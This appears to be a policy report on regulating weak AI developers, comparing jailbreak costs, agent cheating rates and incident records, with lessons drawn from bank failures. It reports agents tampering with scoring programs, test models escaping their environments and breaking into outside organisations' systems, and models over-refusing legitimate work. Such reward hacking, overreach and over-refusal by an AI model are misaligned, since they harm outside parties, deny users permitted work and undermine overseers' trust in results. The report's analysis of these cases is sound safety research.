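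The random attacks and the expert's attacks both produced universal jailbreaks against xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither produced any against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, and finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The expert's attacks included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that finding a universal jailbreak for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

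The lowest cost is $58 and the highest is above $14,000. The median is nearly meaningless because it falls between $278 and $14,000, a gap that contains no models.

FAR.AI also proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a model must resist a set of widely available attacks in those five fields, so that no easily discovered variant works reliably. FAR.AI set the bar so that developers could meet it with publicly described defences that several competitors already use. In terms of the peer ceiling, it is asking laggards to adopt existing practices, which two of the four developers had not done. FAR.AI stresses that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure.

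The dollar figures are better treated as a ranking than as real prices. They assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's own software. The tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, so a skilled attacker might break the two strongest models for less. The automatic scoring missed about 24% of the successful attacks in a sample that people checked, and nobody verified whether the harmful answers were correct. These problems seem unlikely to reverse the ranking, since some models failed hundreds of times and others never did. More broadly, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to compare safeguards across models, so another tester could reasonably measure something else.

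Newer models have also appeared since July. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. The gap between the two companies is far smaller than in FAR.AI's results, but the two tests differ too much for this to show that Google has caught up.

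Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack anonymous models. In a November 2026 contest, 2.8% of attempts succeeded overall, with rates ranging from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An attacker can try repeatedly, which raises the chance of success. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give a 70% chance of breaking Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and a 3% chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra. A hundred attempts would raise the chance for GPT-6.1 Terra to 26%.

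### The cheapest way in

A misuser who can use any of the four models FAR.AI tested needs $58, the cost of breaking Grok 4.5. If xAI brought Grok up to the level of the two best models, the cheapest option would be Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278. That is nearly five times as much, but an extra $220 would deter few people planning a mass killing. If Google then brought Gemini up to the same level, the cheapest option would cost at least $14,000.

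Fixing only Gemini, the weakest model, would achieve little because Grok would still cost $58. Under the weakest-link rule, when a second firm is nearly as weak as the weakest, a government needs to improve both or its effort will be mostly wasted.

An average would be a worse guide. If breaking each of the two strongest models costs exactly $14,000, the average across all four is $7,084. Doubling the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 would raise the average to $10,584, and increasing the cost of breaking Grok to $14,000 would raise it to about $10,570. The two improvements look almost equal by this measure, although stronger protection for Claude would leave the cheapest route at $58.

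### Adding an open-weight model

FAR.AI's leaderboard ranked only closed models, but SaferAI has tested an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. Some of those refusals would also have frustrated people doing legitimate work, so not all of them are to Anthropic's credit.

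If GLM-5.2 joined the other four models, the cost of getting past safeguards would be close to zero for any task it could do. Fixing Grok and Gemini would then help only with tasks that GLM-5.2 can't do. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in these fields. Stronger safeguards on closed models might therefore delay access to this help by a few months, until an open-weight model offers it. That delay could still be valuable if, for example, it lets software companies fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

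Better refusal training would not fully solve the problem, because users can remove it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, measured how much more dangerous open-weight models became after their safeguards were removed, and found that the increase was greater for larger models. Artificial Analysis therefore tests open-weight models without any separate safety filters.

Some evidence points the other way. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that open-weight and closed models had broadly similar safety scores, except on biological risks, where open-weight models scored notably worse. The overall comparison is useful for someone choosing a chatbot, but the difference on biological risks may matter most for misuse.

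### Do the rankings agree?

Gray Swan also tests whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four open-weight models did poorly, cheating between 16.6% and 44.1% of the time, but two closed models did worse.

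Four developers have results on all of these measures:

| Developer | Overall grade score, Future of Life Institute | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Cost of a universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues | Agent cheating rate, Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | Over $14,000 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | Over $14,000 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | 2.01 | 20% | $278 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
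| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | $58 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in every column, with Google third and xAI fourth. This fits the finding from research on ordinary management that a firm good at one practice tends to be good at others. However, the evidence in the two left-hand columns overlaps, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks.

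The table also makes Google look better than it should, because Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. A developer's cheaper model can behave much worse than its flagship, and a rating of the flagship alone would miss this. To assess misuse risk, an inspector should consider every model a company still offers that is capable enough to be misused, and judge the company by the one with the weakest safeguards.

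Outside these four companies, the rankings agree less. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Institute put Google DeepMind well ahead. They explain that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments, whereas broader ratings also count other work, such as safety research. Z.ai is the median firm in the Institute's ranking, but its GLM-5.2 model refused nothing in SaferAI's tests. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, so Google would not be the first company to inspect for that risk.

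The lowest positions in the two policy ratings cannot be compared, because neither rating includes the other's weakest firm. Stelling and colleagues ranked Cohere last, and the Institute ranked Mistral last. A separate test supports Mistral's low position, at least for older models. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* reports attacks on ten models with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4 and 96% of the time against a small Mistral model. But eight of the ten models had failure rates above 70%, so fixing Mistral's model would have left misusers with plenty of others.

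The evidence gives regulators good reason to look first at xAI among the large American developers, but it is too thin to identify the weakest developer in the world.

### Telling whether the floor has risen

A higher floor is poor evidence by itself that a new inspection law has made any firm more careful, because the floor also rises when the weakest firm closes. The simplest check is to compare the same firms at both dates. Eight firms appear in both of the Institute's last two editions. Meta's grade rose from D to D+, three firms' grades stayed the same and four fell. Even without Mistral, which is not among the eight, the floor fell from D- to F, as xAI and DeepSeek both dropped from D to F.

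Changes in the method could explain part of that fall. The Institute added two indicators, on military use and on the handling of safety incidents, and one reviewer joined the panel. For the first time, xAI also did not return the survey, so it may have become more secretive rather than more careless. Rescoring both years on the 35 indicators they share, with the same reviewers, would help separate these explanations.

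The next edition could create the opposite illusion, that the weakest firms have improved. If the Institute dropped both DeepSeek and Mistral and every other score stayed the same, the lowest score would rise from 0.33 to 0.65. Anyone tracking the lowest score should therefore keep scoring firms that leave the list for as long as people can use their models.

A company that adds firm commitments to its safety framework will immediately score better with Stelling and colleagues, even if it has not yet hired anyone to test its models. The improvement is more believable if its models also do better in independent tests. In FAR.AI's tests, for example, the expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons against xAI's Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields, and the random attacks produced more universal jailbreaks against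 it overall than against Grok 4.3. xAI appears to have fixed one serious weakness without improving its safeguards in general.

Chance can also make a floor appear to rise. The firm with the lowest score in a test is often both weak and unlucky, so it tends to do better next time even if it changes nothing. Scores can have large uncertainty, as with Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate of 4.1%, for which Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Safeguards can also change quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its biological safety test changed from one day to the next. An inspector can guard against both problems by using one round of tests to identify the laggards and several later rounds to measure their progress.

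Finally, the test has to stay equally difficult. Developers often patch well-known attacks, so a model can pass last year's test without being any harder to break. But if the testers switch to harder attacks, a firm that has improved may appear not to have. FAR.AI plans to update its Minimal Standard as attacks and defences develop, so it would need to run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for a developer to fix only the questions it expects.

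## Checking which developers AI incidents have come from

If the least careful developers cause most of the harm, most serious AI incidents should come from companies with poor ratings. Some do, but in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which did best in the ratings, each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

### Incidents at low-rated developers

The clearest case at a low-rated company involves xAI's chatbot Grok, which has a public account on X, a social network that xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began asking the account to undress real women and children in photographs. Requests surged after Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini on 31 December. Over nine days the account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*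 (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, which suggests more than 23,000 in total.

The company responded in stages. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" posted by Grok's account. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January. The following week it said that even paying users could no longer ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app or website. By then, several governments were investigating.

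Grok did more damage than earlier tools because xAI had built it into a large social network, not just because its safeguards were weak. Websites for making fake nude pictures already existed, and one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center, told Conger and colleagues that no earlier tool had been so easy to use or so widely distributed. The incident fits the rule that multiplies each firm's use by its harm per use better than it fits the weakest-link rule.

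Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, some of which praised Hitler, also spread through X. xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed a code update that it said had been live for 16 hours.

Misuse of open-weight models is harder to document because the developers cannot monitor it. The evidence in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) is mostly anecdotal. For example, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models that users have modified with one popular method for removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. That shows demand, but some of it comes from legitimate users, such as police simulating terrorist attacks.

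A better-documented case comes from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In 2026 it found files that a Chinese-speaking hacker's AI agent had accidentally exposed to the internet. The hacker, who had tried to break into more than 460 systems, had set up or tested models from several companies and settled on DeepSeek's for automated attacks. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked some requests and that it had disabled an account it linked to the campaign.

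This looks like the shopping around that the weakest-link rule assumes, although Unit 42 only inferred the hacker's motive. The automated attacks using DeepSeek all failed, and the confirmed break-ins, including data theft from three organisations, came from attacks the hacker ran by hand. There were signs that the hacker had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to prepare attacks, but no chat logs survived to confirm it. The hacker used DeepSeek's model through the company's own online service, so DeepSeek could have monitored and blocked them as OpenAI did.

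Attackers can also misuse models with stronger safeguards. Lawfare describes a relatively unskilled hacker who used two such models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and met very little resistance. Attackers may also choose a model for reasons other than weak safeguards. According to a summary by OODA Loop, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. DeepSeek's models were popular with hackers in China because they perform well and are easy to customise. The researchers could not always tell which model a group had used.

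### Incidents at high-rated developers

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but it did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. During an OpenAI test of their hacking ability, the models had left the test environment and taken the answers from Hugging Face's database. They had also got into accounts on four other online services.

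OpenAI shut down the research model and tightened its internal controls, accepting that this would slow its research. It asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what happened, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier evidence of trouble, including agents gaining administrator access to part of its cloud systems.

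The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations, beginning in April. The worst intrusion exposed passwords and several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests, notified the organisations it could reach and began discussing an outside review with METR. It said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although an outside testing company had run the environments. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

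These incidents count against a simple version of the weakest-firm view, because developers with better practice harmed outsiders. The harm came partly from capability, since a model that could not hack would have done no damage, and partly from ordinary carelessness. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied largely on one layer of protection where it needed several.

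Both companies had also switched off safeguards that protect the public versions of their models, in order to measure what the models could do. Tests of released models, such as FAR.AI's, therefore reveal little about this danger. A developer can have the strongest safeguards on its released models and still contain a model poorly during testing. A developer that never tested for hacking could not have had this accident, but it would release its models without knowing what they could do. The danger also arises outside developers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations.

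After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, OpenAI said that the suspect had described gun violence to ChatGPT. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, OpenAI had reviewed the chats and banned the account, but it did not contact the police until after the attack because it had seen no credible, imminent threat. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The company introduced parental controls the next month.

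A very popular chatbot can cause more total harm than a more dangerous rival with few users. The cases at OpenAI therefore show that a regulator who looked only at the developer with the weakest safety practices could miss most of the harm of this kind, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT is worse than its competitors.

### Counting incidents by developer

Individual cases can support almost any view, so it is better to count incidents by company. The AI Incident Database makes this possible by listing the incidents linked to each company and recording whether the company developed the system, deployed it or both. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). Other collections are less useful for comparing companies. For example, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children but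 did not record who had developed or deployed the systems.

The best-rated developers rank high in raw incident counts. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examined 1,901 incidents and linked OpenAI to more of them than any company that files reports with the US securities regulator, except Google's parent, Alphabet. Among companies that don't file such reports, Anthropic was linked to the third most, behind OpenAI and TikTok and ahead of X. However, the study warns that media coverage gives too much weight to large, English-speaking companies.

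The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. The intrusion at Hugging Face is one entry in the database, and so is an agent's reported attempt to delete one person's emails. Some entries name several developers, such as a report that leading chatbots repeated Russian disinformation.

A fair comparison would also have to adjust for how much each developer's systems are used. If one developer has 80% of the industry's use and 50 recorded incidents, and another has 2% and 10, the second has a fifth as many incidents but eight times as many per unit of use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how to adjust for use for a type of system, such as mental-health chatbots. It divides incidents by a measure of exposure, allows for delays in reporting, and uses Google search trends to separate real changes in risk from changes in public attention.

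The same method could in principle compare developers, but it would need reliable figures for how much people use each developer's models. Companies could supply these for models on their own servers. For open-weight models, downloads are a weak substitute, because one copy might sit unused while another serves thousands of people. Existing incident counts by developer therefore cannot show whether careful firms have fewer incidents relative to how much their models are used.

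### Incidents missing from the record

A more serious problem is that developers who look for incidents find more of them, and adjusting for use would not solve this. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed that its models had broken in. If Anthropic had not kept records and searched them, those intrusions would probably have stayed unknown. Hugging Face noticed its intruder but could not identify it, and OpenAI's security team had separately spotted the activity.

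*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the stages an incident must pass through to enter a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. Whoever runs the database must then pick up the report and decide that it is in scope. Incidents drop out at every stage, and the losses compound.

Suppose that two developers each have 100 similar incidents. If 80% of the first developer's incidents pass each of the first five stages, but only 50% of the second's do, the database will contain 33 incidents from the first and 3 from the second. The first developer will look more than ten times as bad because it and its users are better at noticing and reporting incidents. Even if the second developer had 500 incidents, only about 16 would reach the database.

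Researchers who build statistics from these sources know about the problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares growth in incidents with growth in use, drawing partly on disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. It warns that such figures depend on how much a company invests in detection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered, although European law has begun to require some developers to report serious incidents.

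The bias is much weaker for harms that outsiders can see. xAI could not have kept millions of public images out of the news, even if it had wanted to. The bias is strongest for accidents inside a company and for misuse on a private computer. If no break-ins by a secretive developer's models have been reported, that is therefore weak evidence that none have happened. A similar search of every developer's test records would give much better evidence, and Anthropic has urged other companies to search theirs.

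### How long dangerous capabilities stay with careful firms

The incident record so far may also understate how much laggards will matter, because other developers soon match what the leading models can do. Estimates of the delay depend on the ability measured. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index combining many tests. Its latest estimate for hacking, listed in *Open-weight models*, is six to seven months as of October 2026.

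UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had reached a similar result in July. It put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking, because Epoch AI uses different tests and its estimate for general ability rose from three months to four.

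The delay matters because safeguards may not spread along with capabilities. Suppose a careful developer trains the first model able to break into a certain kind of company network, and its safeguards stop every criminal who tries to use it. About half a year later, somebody else releases an open-weight model with the same ability and easily removable safeguards. That one release is enough to make the ability available to criminals, despite the careful developer's precautions. On this argument, the amount of misuse that eventually happens depends on laggards, because leaders' safeguards can only delay it.

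A test by the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, gives this some support. They examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for the earlier open-weight model GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The delay still kept the strongest abilities out of reach, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

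The main reply is that defenders can use the delay to fix weaknesses. If a software company with early access to the strongest closed models finds a flaw in January and its customers install the fix by March, an open-weight model that could exploit the flaw in July comes too late. Defenders can also use open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 log entries from the July intrusion after the safeguards on American models interfered with the analysis. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

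Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated. He told The Next Web that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. A published repair can even help attackers for a while, because it shows where the weakness was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox repairs into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

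The reply therefore works best for software that updates itself quickly. It works less well for hospitals with old equipment, and probably worst for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far more to develop and distribute than a software update. The delay may also differ in biology, since these estimates cover only hacking and general ability. For hacking, laggards seem likely to matter most where repairs take longer than about half a year.

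Accidents could spread the same way as misuse. The January intrusion that Anthropic found late involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By June, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the British institute's short hacking tasks, though it matched only the older Opus 4.5 on the institute's long simulated attacks. People who download GLM-5.2 may therefore already be able to run agents that could cause a similar accident, and the model's developer would have no test records that could reveal it.

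## Comparing with finance: weak banks and shared mistakes

The record of AI incidents is too patchy to show whether careless developers cause most of the harm. Bank failures are much better documented, because banks publish accounts, government examiners inspect them regularly, and a large failure usually leads to an official inquiry. The crises of 2007–2008 and 2023 provide evidence that weak banks do more than their share of the damage and that sound banks can fail together by making the same mistake.

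### Banks with weak risk management

Before the first crisis, American banks had bought large amounts of securities backed by risky mortgages, mostly with short-term borrowing. Some banks came through the crash much better than others. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) investigated why by scoring the risk management of 72 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) in each year from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

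The score combined six facts, mostly from public filings. Four concerned the chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the whole company: whether the bank had one, whether they ranked as an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. These were included because a junior risk officer would struggle to overrule a trader who brings in millions. The other two facts were whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. The weights came from principal component analysis, a statistical method that found the combination of the six facts that captured the most variation between banks. The median score was 0.56, and half of all scores lay between 0.40 and 0.81.

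Ellul and Yerramilli then checked whether a bank's average score for 2005 and 2006 predicted its results in 2007 and 2008. Banks with higher scores had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. They also had lower tail risk, meaning the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days. A score one standard deviation higher went with a tail risk about 11% lower, for example an average fall of about 9% instead of 10%. The difference in return on assets was much larger, at 89% of the average, partly because the average was low in those years.

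Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010, which removes any constant difference between banks, such as a cautious culture. Stronger controls in one year were still associated with lower tail risk in the next. A frightened bank might tighten its controls and sell its riskiest assets at the same time, though Ellul and Yerramilli's further tests suggest this is not the whole explanation.

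Banks that scored well on risk management seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities, but the link lost statistical significance after a fuller adjustment for size. The largest banks held disproportionately many. They also tended to have good scores, yet their tail risk was higher than their other characteristics would predict, perhaps because they expected the government to rescue them. Inspecting only the banks with the weakest controls would therefore have missed much of the danger.

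The study also gives reason to doubt the popular remedy of appointing a chief risk officer. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, in the middle of the crisis. By then only about half of these officers ranked as executives, and a third were among the five best paid at their bank. Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that banks may appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors without giving the managers real power. A regulator that made AI developers appoint a risk executive would need to check whether that person could stop a release.

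The weakest banks also learned little from Russia's 1998 financial crisis, which caused heavy losses at some American banks. Banks with above-median tail risk that year had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, and they improved it no faster. Ellul and Yerramilli cite another study, which found that the institutions that did worst in 1998 were also among the worst in 2007 and 2008. A careless AI developer may be just as slow to reform after a near miss.

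### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It invested heavily in bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. According to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

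Whether the bank looked like a laggard beforehand depends on the measure. It had 31 open supervisory findings, or problems that examiners had told it to fix. That was about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. But the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, a summary of the Fed's own inquiry, records that supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021. They rated its liquidity, the ability to meet withdrawals, as strong.

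Counting findings would have identified the right bank, but most of the findings had little to do with its collapse. Of the 31 on the Federal Reserve's list, 15 concern computer systems, data or suppliers, six concern liquidity, and only one, from November 2022, concerns interest rates. Examiners had noticed the interest-rate problem in 2020, 2021 and 2022 without issuing a finding. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the examiners had been assertive about the wrong risks. Ratings that count how many good practices an AI developer has adopted could mislead in the same way, because a developer might fix a dozen minor faults and leave the important one unfixed.

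Supervision also lagged behind the bank's growth. The Federal Reserve applied stricter supervision to banks with over $100 billion in assets, and examiners spent fewer hours on this bank between 2017 and 2019 even as it grew quickly towards that size. After it passed $100 billion in 2021, a new team needed time to understand it and was reluctant to overturn a recent good rating. The team found weak liquidity management in November 2021. When the bank failed sixteen months later, supervisors were still drafting an agreement that would require it to fix its problems.

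Accounts differ on who was to blame for the delay. The 2023 inquiry partly blamed looser rules and pressure on supervisors to reduce the burden on banks. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, announced the preliminary findings of an outside review. Campbell (2026) explains in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the review mainly reassesses three earlier government reviews. The findings blame a culture in which examiners felt personally safer doing nothing than risking a mistake, and reject the claim that looser rules caused the delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to rewrite history, and the Federal Reserve did not release the full report. In both accounts, supervisors had seen serious weaknesses and acted too late. Examination teams must now tell their superiors every month about any case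 where they were unsure whether to act.

The American Prospect (2026) reports that Signature Bank collapsed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and First Republic Bank seven weeks later. The three were among the four largest bank failures in American history. Like Silicon Valley Bank, the other two relied heavily on uninsured deposits. Its failure could endanger them even if it owed them no money, because their customers could see what had happened to its customers and withdraw their own deposits. Regulators had kept the strictest rules for the eight banks they considered most important to the system, which did not include Silicon Valley Bank.

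The other two banks had weaknesses of their own, so this is weaker support for watching the weakest firm than it looks. The American Prospect argues that poor risk management and inattentive supervisors brought down all three. If so, rescuing or reforming only Silicon Valley Bank might have delayed the panic until another bank whose depositors were quick to leave announced a loss. The Federal Reserve's inquiry can't settle this, because it stops at 8 March 2023.

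### When every bank makes the same bet

Many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in value in 2008 had top credit ratings, so a bank that bought them could believe it was being prudent. The danger came from so many banks buying them. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, modelled how prudent choices by separate banks can make the whole system fragile. A bank reduces its own chance of failing by spreading its money over several assets. But if all banks spread their money in the same way, they hold the same assets, and losses that ruin one bank will ruin the others too.

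A small example with two banks and two assets shows how this works. In a given year, each asset has a 90% chance of keeping its value, an 8% chance of losing half and a 2% chance of becoming worthless, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 30% of its money.

A bank that holds only one asset fails whenever that asset falls, which is 10% of the time. A bank that splits its money equally between two assets survives if one loses half its value, because the bank then loses only 25%. It fails if either asset becomes worthless (a chance of 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%) or if both lose half (0.08², or 0.64%), for a total of 4.6%.

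| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks split their money equally |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that at least one fails | 19% | 4.6% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Splitting the money makes each bank less than half as likely to fail, but makes a double failure 4.6 times as likely. With different assets, exactly one bank fails 18% of the time and both fail 1% of the time, so splitting is better only if a double failure costs less than five times as much as a single one. It could easily cost more, because a surviving bank can take over a failed bank's customers, and a double failure leaves no bank to do so.

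Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage banks to diversify in different ways. Suppose there are four such assets, and one bank splits its money between the first two while the other splits its money between the last two. Each still fails 4.6% of the time, but they fail together only 0.2% of the time. But either bank could cut its own risk of failure to 2.1% by spreading its money over all four. If both did so, a supervisor who judged each bank separately would approve, even though they would now fail together 2.1% of the time, ten times as often as before.

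In the model, the expected cost of multiple failures depends largely on how much risk banks carry and how different their holdings are. Since the crisis, regulators have paid more attention to how different the holdings are. *Risk Entanglement in the Finance-State Nexus* describes a shift away from assuming that a financial system is stable if each of its institutions is stable.

Shared mistakes only partly explain the 2008 crisis, though. Much of the danger was common to the industry, but the weaker banks suffered more from it. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with better controls fared better.

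### One safety practice for every firm

The same argument applies to safety practices. If a regulator brings every firm up to one standard practice, each firm may become safer, but they will all share any flaw in that practice. European insurers may already have this problem, because EU rules require them to use approved risk models and only a few companies supply these. *A simulation of the insurance industry* found that relying on too few risk models made simulated insurers go bankrupt more often. However, it also cites other researchers who think a system-wide insurance crisis is unlikely under the EU rules.

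Suppose ten AI developers each use their own test for a dangerous capability, and each test has an independent 10% chance of missing it. A regulator then replaces these with a single test that has a 4% chance of missing it. The chance that all ten developers miss the capability rises from one in ten billion to 4%, but the chance that at least one misses it falls from 65% to 4%.

If a single release is enough for a catastrophe, as with a model that helps someone make a pathogen, the common test is a huge improvement. It is worse if safety depends on having an alternative. For example, a hospital that uses two companies' models to check each other's advice gains little if both have the same blind spot. So the case against uniform practice is strongest for harms that get disproportionately worse when several firms fail together, and weakest where the weakest-link rule applies. (Real developers'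 tests already overlap, so both the 65% and the one in ten billion exaggerate the contrast.)

A regulator can get most of both benefits by requiring the common test and letting each developer add a different one. If each additional test independently misses the danger 10% of the time, the chance that at least one developer misses it falls to 2.6%, and the chance that all ten do is negligible. This costs more, and it works only if the additional tests really are different, which they aren't if all ten developers hire the same outside tester.

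The risk of shared mistakes is therefore a poor reason to leave laggards alone. A laggard that met FAR.AI's Minimal Standard by copying its competitors' defences would also copy their gaps. But while its own safeguards are as easy to break as Grok 4.5's, the fact that they differ from its competitors' doesn't protect anyone from misuse.

### Using these lessons for AI

Bank supervisors can start with a capital ratio, which compares a bank's own funds with its assets to show how much it can lose before it fails. AI safety has no measure as general. The cost of a jailbreak is useful for only one kind of danger. Capital also absorbs losses from causes that nobody foresaw, whereas a filter against questions about pathogens does nothing about an agent that escapes from a test. The closest equivalent to capital in AI may be the ability to withdraw a model quickly, which the developer of an open-weight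 model gives up at release.

Even a bank's capital can be a misleading sign of its safety. Supervisors gave Silicon Valley Bank's parent company the highest available grade for capital in August 2022 and again in October, five months before the bank failed. Laws that force a regulator to act when a bank's capital falls too low can therefore miss a failing bank, and an AI law with a single numerical trigger would have the same weakness.

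Banks have also failed often enough for researchers to test their ratings. Ellul and Yerramilli used sixteen years of scores for 72 companies, a period that included two crises. Only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks, and their worst possible accidents have not happened, so nobody can yet say whether a D+ developer is more dangerous than a C+ one. Researchers could still follow the bank study's order by scoring developers now and later comparing those scores, unchanged, with incidents per unit of use. Scoring first would prevent them from marking a company down because it had just been in the news.

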